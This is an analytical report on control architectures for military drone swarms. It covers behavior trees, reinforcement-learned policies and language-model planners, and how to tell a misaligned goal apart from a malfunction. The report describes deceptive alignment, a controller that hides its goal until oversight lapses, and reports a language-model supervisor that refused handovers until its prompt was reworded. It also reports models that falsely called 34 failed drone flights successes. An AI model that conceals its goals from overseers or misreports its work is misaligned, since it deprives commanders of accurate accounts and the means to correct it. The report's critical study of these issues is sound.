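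where *E* is the number of attackers destroyed, *t* is the time in seconds until the defense fails, and *L* is the number of friendly drones that survive. They subtract points for survivors because drones left over after a failed defense suggest that the group held back. But the formula makes losing a friendly drone worth as much as 100 more seconds of protection. The tuned tree did improve the defense, which lasted 27 percent longer and destroyed slightly more attackers. It also left fewer survivors, 1.37 on average instead of 1.73, and Giacomossi and colleagues count this as a possible sign of success. A commander who needs the drones again the next day might not.

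### Learned policies against scripts

Researchers often report that a learned policy beats a scripted one. How much this means depends on the script.

The most famous contest is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams entered programs for simulated, one-on-one dogfights, and in August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs had "perfect state information", which no real sensor provides. The organizers also built practice opponents for the teams, and rated their best scripted one as equivalent to a novice pilot and the one they trained by self-play as equivalent to an expert. The trials showed that a learned program could beat a skilled human at one narrow task, but they did not test groups of aircraft.

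In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) studied a decision closer to those of the mission layer. In the simulation, 50 drones attack three protected zones of different value, and a single central policy assigns a target to each of four defensive weapons. Palmas intends the policy to advise a human operator. The reward is zero unless a drone hits a zone, in which case it is negative and proportional to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.70 percent with the learned policy and 52.14 percent with a hand-written rule, a relative reduction of about 22 percent.

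However, the rule was a weak baseline. It ranks attackers by explosive power and distance from the zones but does not account for where each weapon is pointing. Weapons need time to turn, and the learned policy received this information. Weapons under the learned policy were locked on a target 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent under the rule, so part of the gain may come from less turning.

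The rule's formula, as Palmas prints it, also seems to work backward. It divides an attacker's distance from each of the three zones by that zone's value and radius, adds the results, and gives priority to the attacker with the lowest total. Dividing by a large value means that distance from a valuable zone has little effect on the total. With the zones in the study, an attacker at the center of the least valuable zone gets a total of about 0.9, and an equally powerful attacker at the center of the most valuable zone gets about 2.9, so the rule would deal with the attacker at the least valuable zone first. If the code follows the printed formula, the learned policy beat a script whose own objective was misspecified. Palmas mentions other common rules, including one meant to minimize expected loss, but gives no results for them. The attackers also followed precomputed paths and never adapted.

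In an October 2025 air-combat study, Selmonaj and colleagues first trained three policies for flying the aircraft, called attack, engage and defend. They then trained a "commander" policy to choose among them for each aircraft, using only what that aircraft could observe. They trained the commander with three aircraft on each side and ran 1,000 simulated fights at each of three sizes. It won 90 percent of the fights with three on each side, 87 percent with five and 83 percent with ten. The opponents had the same kind of flying skills but picked among the three at random, with fixed odds of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The results show that choosing according to the situation beats choosing at random, but the study had no scripted baseline. A short script that chose among the same three policies would have been a better test of whether the choice needs learning.

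Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a policy without the two levels, and it won none of its fights even though it could observe everything. But it also lacked the gradual curriculum and league play, so the comparison doesn't show which omission made the difference. The result suggests that learned controllers still depend heavily on structure that people design.

Dantas and colleagues kept even more of that structure. In a fighter's behavior tree, they replaced only the node that handles the engagement and left the branches for collision avoidance, reacting to threats and returning to base unchanged. Brazilian Air Force pilots watched recordings and recognized mutual support and coordinated maneuvers from their own training. That is encouraging, but Dantas and colleagues don't report whether the learned node did better than the handwritten one it replaced. They say that replacing a single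 node kept the system inspectable, which is true of the tree around that node. In the radar search, an engineer could replace branches 4 and 5 with a learned policy and still read exactly when a drone must turn back or fly home, but not what it is searching for in between.

Stronger scripts exist. Giacomossi and colleagues estimate that their drones had enough ammunition to destroy about 105 attackers on average, and their tuned behavior tree destroyed 102.1, so a learned policy could add only about three. Fairer comparisons are also possible. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), a study of five drones that follow a leader past obstacles, gave every method the same sensor data and tuned each until they all flew about equally well in open space, then tested them among obstacles. Neither the interception study nor the air-combat studies took comparable care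 with a scripted baseline. Their results are good evidence that policies can learn useful teamwork in simulation, but much weaker evidence that a good engineer could not have matched it with a behavior tree.

### From simulation to flight

Every simulator gets something wrong, such as the wind, radio delay or sensor noise. A policy may come to rely on these errors and then fail in the air. The aircraft in Dantas and colleagues' work fight at constant altitude, and nobody has yet tested the policy on aircraft hardware. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues connected their trained aircraft to a commercial simulator that defense organizations use, where people can fly with or against them (*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, 2025). This is a useful check on whether a policy works outside the software it was trained in, though the second environment is also a simulation.

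A policy trained in simulation can fly a group of real drones. Chiu and colleagues flew theirs without retraining on six palm-sized quadrotors, indoors and outdoors, at up to 2 meters per second. It ran on a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. In simulations with up to 24 quadrotors, it succeeded about 10 percent more often than two leading planners. The policy handles only flight control, below the mission layer. It sets the thrust of each rotor, and a simple conventional planner determines where each quadrotor goes.

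The most prominent flights with large aircraft are part of DARPA's AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) program. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reports that the agency invited proposals in November 2022 for software for several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. The program's flights so far have been much more limited. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet carries a kit called VENOM that lets the pilot hand control to the software, or take it back, with a switch. Aerospace America reports that on the first flight a test pilot took off, handed control to the software, and took it back to land.

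In earlier tests, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights, but Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed the program, told Aerospace America that they had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. Agents on the VENOM jets must use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet. That brings them closer to the formal model above, in which no aircraft knows the full state.

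Flights with several aircraft are still only planned. Valpiani described a sequence like a human pilot's training: dogfighting, then one-against-one fights at growing distances, then two against two, and finally four against four, with jamming and simulated weapons added at some point. He said that a new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient in the four-against-four stage. In August 2026, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* gave 12 to 24 months for the move from one aircraft to several. Simulation is further ahead. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, analyzed simulated two-against-two engagements by AIR agents. One of their models predicted the winner with 87.8 percent accuracy after one minute. Such a model could help engineers find when a fight was lost, but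 a correct prediction doesn't explain what the agents were trying to do.

It is also unclear how the agent in the F-16 was trained. Aerospace America reports that the agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation, but DARPA declined to tell the magazine which contractors had developed them. BAE Systems, which won a $4 million contract for the program's first phase, says it will train its models with machine learning, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *DARPA awards BAE Systems $4 million for tactical autonomy program*. This describes the company's plans, and machine learning includes many methods besides reinforcement learning. The July flight is therefore good evidence that AI software can fly a standard fighter, but weak evidence about any particular training method.

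For now, a pilot in the cockpit can take over if the agent behaves strangely. DARPA's *AIR* program page says the software will later move to an uncrewed combat aircraft. Someone will then have to take over by radio, or another program on board will have to decide when to override the agent.

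## Language models as mission planners

A language model can suggest what a group of drones should do next without engineers first writing a behavior tree or training a policy for that kind of mission. Because it was trained on large amounts of text, it can connect an order such as "search the valley and stay off the ridge" with areas, routes and limits. But orders in ordinary language leave many details open. The model fills in some of these details itself, and the commander may not see its choices before the drones act on them.

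### From an order to a flight

In most systems the model only reads and writes text, and ordinary software does the rest. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, describe a typical arrangement called COLA, which they built with U.S. Air Force money at the company Stottler Henke. A "mission supervisor" talks to the operator and to three drone agents, one per aircraft. COLA uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and works in a loop:

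1. The software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains the order, the state of the drones, the conversation so far, the rules and some worked examples.
2. The prompt also lists the functions that the model may use and explains what each one needs to know.
3. The model replies in JSON, a rigid text format that other programs can read. The reply must be a list of function calls, a request for clarification or an answer to a question.
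4. An ordinary program carries out the calls, and the autopilot on each aircraft does the flying.
5. The drones report their positions, batteries and progress, and the software puts these into the next prompt.

When an operator types "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model returns two function calls. One recalls the yellow drone, and the other assigns waypoints 25 to 28 to the blue drone.

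The model can order only what is on its list of functions. This list can be long. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system with 98 functions, whose descriptions take up about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in every request. Restricting the output makes a model faster. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the TypeFly system confines the model to a tiny drone language with commands such as "takeoff" and "rotate". The model then writes a program in under half a second, about ten times faster than in systems that let it write free-form code.

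The reports in step 5 matter just as much, because the prompt is the model's only source of information about the drones. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025) tested a planner on six missions with and without this feedback. Its success rate fell from 100 percent to zero without it.

### Three roles

The same language model could serve as a translator, a plan author or a standing planner, depending on how engineers connect it to the drones. As a translator, it turns an order into fixed commands and plays no further part in the mission. As a plan author, it writes a whole plan, perhaps as a behavior tree, which a person or program checks before launch. As a standing planner, it keeps revising the drones' tasks while they fly.

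Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes an order from the Pentagon's guidance to industry that tells vehicles to stay where they are, save power and wait for new orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Any officer would understand this, but a drone needs more specific instructions: whether to hover or land, what counts as a threat, and what to do when one crosses the line.

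The drones can wait longer if they land than if they hover, but they may not be able to see the line from the ground. Suppose they are quadcopters with 80 percent charge that need 20 percent to get home. If hovering uses 2 percentage points a minute and sitting on the ground with the sensors on uses 0.1, they can wait half an hour in the air or ten hours on the ground.

A translator might return this:

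```
{"commands": [
  {"function": "hold", "mode": "hover"},
  {"function": "watch_line", "line": "Bravo",
   "contact": "any vehicle", "response": "alert"}
]}
```

The order does not contain the words "hover", "any vehicle" or "alert". The model picked them from the values that engineers had allowed for each function. An ordinary program then watches the line and applies the same rule to every vehicle. A commander can correct the model's reading of the order only if the system shows it before launch rather than executing the commands at once.

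A plan author might write a short tree:

```
Selector
  1. Sequence
       Condition: battery at 20 percent or below?
       Action:    fly home
  2. Sequence
       Condition: vehicle across Line Bravo?
       Action:    alert the commander
  3. Action:      land and keep watch
```

This time the model has chosen to have the drone land. It has also added a branch for low batteries, which is probably sensible but overrides the instruction to hold position. A commander who reads the tree can object to either choice, but can't see how the drone recognizes a vehicle, because the tree contains only the name of that condition. Whoever built the detector decided how it would recognize vehicles long before the order was given.

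A standing planner can leave "threat" undefined until something moves. When a pickup truck crosses the line, the model uses the camera image and any other information it has about the area to decide whether to raise the alarm. Judging each case this way may be closer to what the commander meant, since a good sentry would not report every farmer. But nobody has approved the definition the model applies, and it may judge a second, identical truck differently. It may also move a drone 200 meters for a better view. If the radio link is down, the commander learns about these decisions only afterward.

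### Trees that language models write

CommandSwarm, a system by Majeed and Majid, uses a language model to write a swarm's plan as a behavior tree. They compared eleven fairly small open models and chose one with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Without examples in the prompt, none of the trees it wrote for 50 test commands passed the checking program. After they trained it further on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees, 72 percent passed, and adding two examples to the prompt raised this to 98 percent.

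Passing means that a tree has the right form and uses only permitted actions. Majeed and Majid also measured how closely the text of each tree matched a reference tree, but they acknowledge that a close match doesn't establish that the tree has the right meaning. In the radar search, for example, swapping the branches for flying home and reporting would keep all the same words but could drain a drone's battery.

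*BTGenBot-2* (2026) applied a stricter test, counting a tree as a success only if it ran and achieved the goal. A small model given only the task and a list of actions succeeded 84.61 percent of the time and beat GPT-5 Thinking by almost 14 percent. It needed 11 seconds per tree on a modest graphics card. That is fast enough for planning before launch, but a drone flying at 15 meters per second would cover 165 meters while waiting for a new tree.

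Some failures are easy to catch because the tree doesn't run. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal mismatch" for a harder kind, in which the tree passes the checks and finishes normally but the robot hasn't done its task. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) suggests how common this is in systems with several controlled parts. With GPT-5, 91.4 percent of attempts produced a workable controller, and 87.9 percent produced one that also satisfied the original order. The paper describes the gap as small, but it means that about one workable controller in 26 didn't carry out the order. The researchers found these cases with checking scripts and manual inspection, and a commander who gives a new order in the field is unlikely to have a script for it.

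Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, raised success on their main missions from 34 to 88 percent by adding more checks before launch. They first check whether a generated drone program uses the right functions and matches the order. They then fly it in a simulator, compare the flight with the order, and have the model try again if something is wrong. However, AI agents do part of the checking, so the result depends partly on a second machine reading of the order.

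### Planners that stay in charge

COLA's supervisor kept working during the flight, which makes it a standing planner, though with a human operator watching. Ludwig and colleagues tested it four times with three small vertical-takeoff aircraft. Each aircraft had a safety pilot, who launched it and then handed over control. The supervisor had to divide a search route among the aircraft, which were then to fly their parts and return by themselves.

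The first flight worked, except that wind made one aircraft miss its last waypoint, so it never started for home and its pilot had to take over. On the second flight, the supervisor refused to accept control, replying that safety conditions were not met. Ludwig and colleagues suspected inconsistent altitude readings and adjusted the code, but the supervisor refused again on the third flight. They then changed safety-related wording in the prompt, and the fourth flight went as planned. The operator also improvised by calling one aircraft home early and giving its waypoints to another.

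Four flights are too few to estimate a success rate, and GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, but the refusals are still informative. When a coded rule blocks a handover, an engineer can find the number that triggered it. In these tests, the engineers reworded a passage of prose and flew again, and the good result doesn't show whether the new wording corrected a misreading or just made the model less cautious. Ludwig and colleagues recommend ordinary, predictable code for safety checks.

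Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, ran a much larger experiment at the Korean company NAVER Cloud, using models that can read images as well as text. In one arrangement, a single model flew four simulated drones by choosing an action for each at every step. In the other, a commander model wrote orders for four sub-agents, each of which flew one drone. The tasks were to find a car by its license plate, to find the right sign among four corridors, and to read three numbers and fly into the corridor marked with their sum.

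| Model | Flying all four drones | Commanding four sub-agents | Commanding, sum task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 93% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 87% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53% | 77% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 43% | 10% |

Delay explains much of the difference for the large models. A model that had to choose four actions at once took about 7 seconds, so the group moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times with sub-agents. The problem with some smaller models was that they often sent all four drones the same instruction.

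The comparison overstates the benefit of the command structure, though. Every sub-agent was Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so a weaker model in command got better pilots as well as an easier job. Only Gemini Robotics-ER 2 had the same pilots in both arrangements, and it gained 23 points, half as much as GPT-5. The scoring was also lenient. An episode counted as a success once any drone declared its arrival at the right place, and wrong declarations were not penalized. Four drones that each flew to a different car could therefore pass without reading any plates. The sum task is the best evidence of planning, because the two leading commanders had worked out the correct sum in all 16 of their successes. Other commanders often reached the right corridor by chance.

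Park and colleagues repeated the sum task with two real quadcopters. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six flights, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. Five of the nine failures came from not finding and reading all the numbers, and three came from misreading them or adding them wrongly. In the ninth, the commander knew the answer but no drone reached the right place.

Speed mattered more when a model flew a single real drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which took 3.5 seconds per step in simulation, failed in all ten flights with a moving target. A model with just 2 billion parameters, trained on drone data, took 0.6 seconds and succeeded in half of them. As a commander, however, the small model scored only 3 percent. These results favor a large model for planning, even if it is slow, and small, fast models for flying.

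Language models have trouble waiting for a set length of time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven models to hold a simulated drone in place for about ten seconds. In 110 trials, only 26 holds were within two seconds of the target, and 53 ended before eight seconds. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by calling another function. When a drone is ordered to hold until a threat appears, an ordinary program should do the waiting. In the same study, a script without a model completed a 38-minute mission despite losing its connection for four minutes. With a model supervising, only three of nine long missions succeeded.

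Models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. Ramos Silva and Burke trace 28 of these reports to their own software, which often returned the word "success" when the drone had accepted a command but not yet moved. Engineers can fix such messages, but in the other 34 cases the false claim originated with the model. False reports matter most after a mission without radio contact, when the planner's account may be the first the commander receives.

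### The Pentagon's Orchestrator

The order about Line Bravo comes from the prize challenge the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in January 2026. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy's earlier SWARM events used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and that its LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones. Software for the DIU challenge has to direct aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different makers.

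According to NextGen Defense, companies must supply only software, and it must work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification. It must combine data from the whole fleet in real time, stay within limits the operator sets, and keep working when GPS and communications fail. According to guidance quoted by Breaking Defense, the software may eventually also have to run without cloud access.

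These requirements point toward a standing planner. Breaking Defense describes voice control as probably the biggest challenge. It says the other hard technical problem is turning an order into a plan for several drones and adapting that plan to new information without stopping to ask a human. A translator can't adapt a plan, and a plan author can handle only the changes its plan already covers.

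The guidance also requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behavior, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible but hard to meet once the link is down. If the drones follow a written tree, the display can use it to estimate what they will probably do next. If they follow a standing planner, the display has to predict what a language model will decide in a situation the commander can't see.

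Companies had twelve days to apply, and those selected had to be ready for the first test within ten days of being notified. Harder stages were to follow over about six months. DIU let no company join after the first stage and dropped any that failed a stage. By November 19 the department was calling the program the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, or AVO, and the challenge was still not complete. So far, the challenge is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not yet of how reliably any company can supply it. The announcement that Newsroom America carried describes the benefits the department expects, such as a lower workload for operators, but contains no test results.

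### Fury

Scout AI, the California startup that makes the Fury orchestrator, has demonstrated this standing planner with explosives. According to TechSpot, which drew on reporting by WIRED, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. Those models sent commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck.

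The available accounts emphasize different aspects of the human role. TechSpot reports that the system completed the strike "without real-time human intervention". Scout AI (2026), in a press release about what appears to be the same demonstration, emphasizes that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before executing it. Both can be true, since a commander could approve the plan and then not intervene while the drones carried it out.

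The scope of the approval matters more. According to Scout AI, after one drone identified the target, Fury autonomously redirected the other vehicles, changed their tasks and arranged the next steps. The commander chose the target if the approved plan named one truck at one location, but a model chose it if the plan only described a kind of truck to look for. Neither account makes clear which happened. Scout AI describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", but many people use "in the loop" only when a human must approve each critical action.

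A Pentagon experiment in January divided the work between human and AI more clearly. One drone led three others against three simulated tanks, and the company Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

Fury also interprets the order twice. The large model gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, which the model on the vehicle then has to interpret. A commander who approves the first plan may not see the second interpretation. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this structure can work well, but Scout AI has not published comparable success rates, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how many attempts came before it. The company expects the system to need at least another year of development before it is ready for use.

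### Is translation harmless?

Translation looks like the safest job for a language model, because people write every function and ordinary software does the rest. The model can still misinterpret a commander's sentence when turning it into waypoints. Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) contrast AI agents with older machines by saying "A waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", which is true of the drone but doesn't rule out an error before it receives the waypoints.

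Ordinary orders leave out preferences. *Distill* (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to clean up a spill when several cleaning products are nearby. Orders can also be ambiguous because of the surroundings. *SG-CoT* (2026) points out that a request for a cup is unclear if there are several cups, or none. Similarly, "follow the truck" becomes unclear if a second truck appears.

Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions, and cites another sample order from the challenge: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". If the vessel's radar can detect the drones at 30 kilometers, they can't obey both parts of the order. A translator that sets the distance to 20 kilometers has prioritized shadowing the vessel over avoiding its radar. The command is valid, so no program reports an error, and the operator may never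 learn that the order required a choice.

A language model that translates orders into plans can't fairly be required to make no choices, since human subordinates interpret orders too, and armies value those who do it well. Even an operator who clicks through menus has to pick a distance. But that operator knows about the choice and can think about the radar, whereas a model's fluent translation can hide the choice from the operator.

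The model can ask the commander to clarify an ambiguous instruction, but only if it notices the ambiguity and the commander is within reach. COLA's format allows the model to request clarification, and *SG-CoT* found that its method was better than earlier ones at asking the right question when one was needed. Engineers can also design functions that do not run until a person has filled in the important values, such as what counts as a threat. This makes the system slower and brings back some of the menus that the Pentagon wants to eliminate.

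Existing tests reveal little about how models make these choices. Majeed and Majid compare each tree with one reference tree, and Park and colleagues' tasks each have one right destination. It would be more useful to give a translator the Line Bravo order a hundred times in slightly different words, then count how often it chose to hover or land and which vehicles it classified as threats.

Translating instructions into commands can still introduce errors, but it involves few choices, and anyone who checks the commands before launch can read them. If the translator defines "threat" too broadly, the drones will raise false alarms under the same rule throughout the mission, and an engineer can find that rule afterward. A model that keeps planning during the mission may reinterpret "threat" for each vehicle and change the rest of the plan accordingly.

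## What would count as a misaligned goal in a drone controller

Suppose the five remaining drones from the radar search end up circling the jammer. If a commander said that they "wanted" the jammer, an engineer still wouldn't know what to repair, because the cause could be a broken receiver, a badly written reward, a wrong lesson from training, or a goal that the software concealed until the radio link failed.

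### Four ways to end up over the jammer

A drone malfunctions when damage, a bug or a lack of skill keeps it from doing what it was designed to do. If water in drone 2's receiver causes the drone to confuse two bearings, it may lead the others to the jammer even though its software is still searching for the radar.

In a misspecification, the controller follows the goal people wrote, but that goal is wrong. Engineers might have rewarded the drones for locating any strong transmitter because nobody thought of jammers. The reward for losing the radar and finding it again is another example.

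Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose the controller was rewarded only for flying to the radar, but the radar was the strongest transmitter in every simulated mission. Training would then reinforce flying to the strongest signal just as much as flying to the radar. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or the red objects.

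An engineer can tell these cases apart by scoring a recording of the jammer flight with the reward program used in training. A high score means the reward was misspecified. A low score means the reward was right, and the engineer then has to judge how well the drones flew. If they divided the area sensibly, allowed for the wind and located the jammer precisely, the policy has misgeneralized. If they flew poorly and ended up near the jammer by chance, they simply failed.

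The remaining possibility is that a controller pursues an unintended goal and behaves as intended only while people can still correct it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a program that makes five runs across a grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will correct it, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three.

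The misgeneralized drones always flew toward the strongest signal, and their behavior did not conceal this goal. Whenever people observed them, that signal was the radar's. A deceptive controller would find the radar in tests because it was being tested. Engineers could distinguish the two by switching on a strong jammer while the commander's link still works. The misgeneralized drones would fly to the jammer, but a deceptive controller would not, at least until the link failed. The result would still be inconclusive if the controller could recognize a staged test.

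Deception requires much more of a controller than misgeneralization does. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the controller must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. A small network that receives only positions, signal strengths and battery levels, and is rewarded for one mission at a time, is unlikely to meet these conditions. A language model is more likely to, because its training text includes descriptions of how people train and test AI.

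On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, beyond the control of their operators. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones had been trained to target fuel canisters, but one miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing all three. By this account, the drone's path was a malfunction, but the people who trained the drones chose fuel canisters as targets. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. However wrong a goal is, though, it is not misaligned with the operators if they intended it. If they had wanted the drones to target only military fuel but had trained them on canisters of every kind, the same choice of target would be a misspecification.

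*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites these deaths in calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that people choose an area and "we know everything will be dead" there. The drones had extreme autonomy, but they did what the people who launched them wanted.

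A misaligned goal can therefore come from a bad reward or from misgeneralization, but not from a malfunction alone. A controller may or may not conceal such a goal.

### What it takes to have a goal

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. A player taking the design stance works through the program, assuming that every part functions properly. A player taking the physical stance traces the physical state of the parts, which is far more laborious but is the only way to predict a malfunction. The best chess computers of the time had become too complex for either method, so a player did better to take the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning and the information the computer had. For Dennett, it doesn't matter whether the computer really has desires, as long as treating it as if it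 did predicts what it will do.

A commander who has lost contact with a group of drones takes the intentional stance when predicting their next move from what would be sensible under the order. If the drones have a misaligned goal, that prediction will fail, and one based on some other goal would succeed. An engineer can predict what a small behavior tree will do by tracing its ticks, without taking the intentional stance.

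The intentional stance can make goals too easy to find. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out how it applies to a thermostat: the device closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that the switch would raise the temperature. Bennett's "unity condition" is stricter. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and describing them all as food-seeking unites them in a way that a purely mechanical account is unlikely to. A thermostat has only one way to warm the room, and its wiring explains that completely.

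This suggests a behavioral test for drones. Engineers can block the direct route, move the transmitter or remove a drone, and see whether the group reaches the same outcome another way.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a candidate goal and model how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a given level of skill and were otherwise as random as possible. They then ask how much better the best of these models predicts the system's real behavior than chance does. For a single decision among *k* actions, the score is

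max<sub>π′</sub> E[log *π′*(action | situation) − log(1/*k*)],

where *π′* ranges over the models for different levels of skill, and E is the average over what the system really does. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right for cheese. A drone that can turn left or right toward a radar gives the same numbers. If it turns the right way with probability *p*, and its mistakes are equally common on both sides, the score is

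ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0 for a drone that turns at random, 0.19 for one that is correct 80 percent of the time, and 0.69 for one that is always correct.

Now suppose that in training the radar was always the strongest transmitter and the drone always turned toward it. The drone scores 0.69 for both the goal "reach the radar" and the goal "reach the strongest signal". Engineers can distinguish the two goals by adding a stronger jammer and choosing each transmitter's side with a separate coin toss. If the drone always turns toward the jammer, it will turn to the radar's side only half the time. Its score for the radar falls to 0, while its score for the strongest signal stays at 0.69.

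The score depends on which outcomes engineers think to measure. If they never record the jammer's side, the drone will seem to have no goal. But any controller that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so that score is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues also found that a system can appear to have a narrower goal than the one it was given. In a small simulated grid, they widened the area that counted as success from one square to four. The best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success had become easier to reach by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed near 35, because the policy always went to the nearest squares. Drones that may land anywhere in a field but always choose the near edge would show a similar gap, which would not matter to a commander.

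Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

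The battery rule in the six-drone tree works like the thermostat. Suppose a gale doubles the charge a drone needs to get home, from 20 percent to 40. The tree still turns the drone around at 20 percent, so the drone comes down halfway home. A planner that took the wind into account would turn it around at 40 percent. The engineers would change the tree's threshold to 40 percent too, if they heard about the gale in time.

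According to Kenton and colleagues, most policies learned by reinforcement also fail this test because they stop changing when training ends. The training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different simulator. A fixed policy that reacts to a new observation has not adapted in this sense, because it already contained that reaction, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that machine-learning weapons adapt in real time. Failing the test therefore does not rule out a misaligned goal in a learned policy, since the drones that fly to the jammer may fail it and still fly there competently. Kenton and colleagues say that a search for goal-directed behavior should often include the process that created the system.

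Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Planning programs fit this definition. A bottle cap doesn't, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching. They say that the cap has a purpose but no goal. Training likewise gives every learned policy a purpose, but whether the policy also has a goal depends on how its network works internally.

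The tests give different answers for the designs in this report:

| Controller | Finds new ways to the same outcome? | Adapts if its actions have new effects? | Compares expected outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior tree | Only ways that its author wrote | No | No |
| Learned policy, fixed after training | Often, in conditions like those in training | Usually not | Depends on what the network learned |
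| Tree with a planner in one action | Yes, while that action runs | Yes, if the planner's model includes the change | Yes |
| Standing language-model planner | Often | It can, if its prompt describes the change | It can write out such a comparison, but its text may not show how it chose |

Some training conditions make an internal search more likely. In a simple model by Hubinger and colleagues, training has a total effort *P* to spend and must prepare a policy for *N* kinds of mission, each needing different behavior. Building a policy that can do an amount *x* of its own searching costs *f*(*x*), and the rest of the effort is spread over the *N* kinds. The best choice of *x* makes

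(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

as large as possible. If *f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>, for example, and *P* is large enough, the best *x* is *N*/2. That is 1 for two kinds of mission and 10 for twenty. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the reasoning is plausible. Ready-made habits are enough for a drone that always flies the same search, while a mission layer that has to cope with anything gains more from planning. A limit on computing time works in the other direction, so a small processor that must choose many times a second favors habits.

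### Can a behavior tree form a misaligned goal?

A plain behavior tree, in which every condition and action is a fixed routine that somebody wrote, chooses actions by whether its conditions are true. If this is right, and if having a goal requires choosing actions by their expected outcomes, then a plain tree has no goals of its own, and so no misaligned ones.

Someone who judges goals by behavior alone can reject the first premise, because the six-drone tree brings drones home from anywhere in the search area and so appears to have the goal of getting home. A stricter test is useful in practice because a controller that can find new means to an unwanted end is harder to contain, and a plain tree can't do this. If engineers delete the branch that sends drones to the jammer, the drones stop going there, whereas a planner whose objective is to reach the jammer will search for another route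 when one is closed off.

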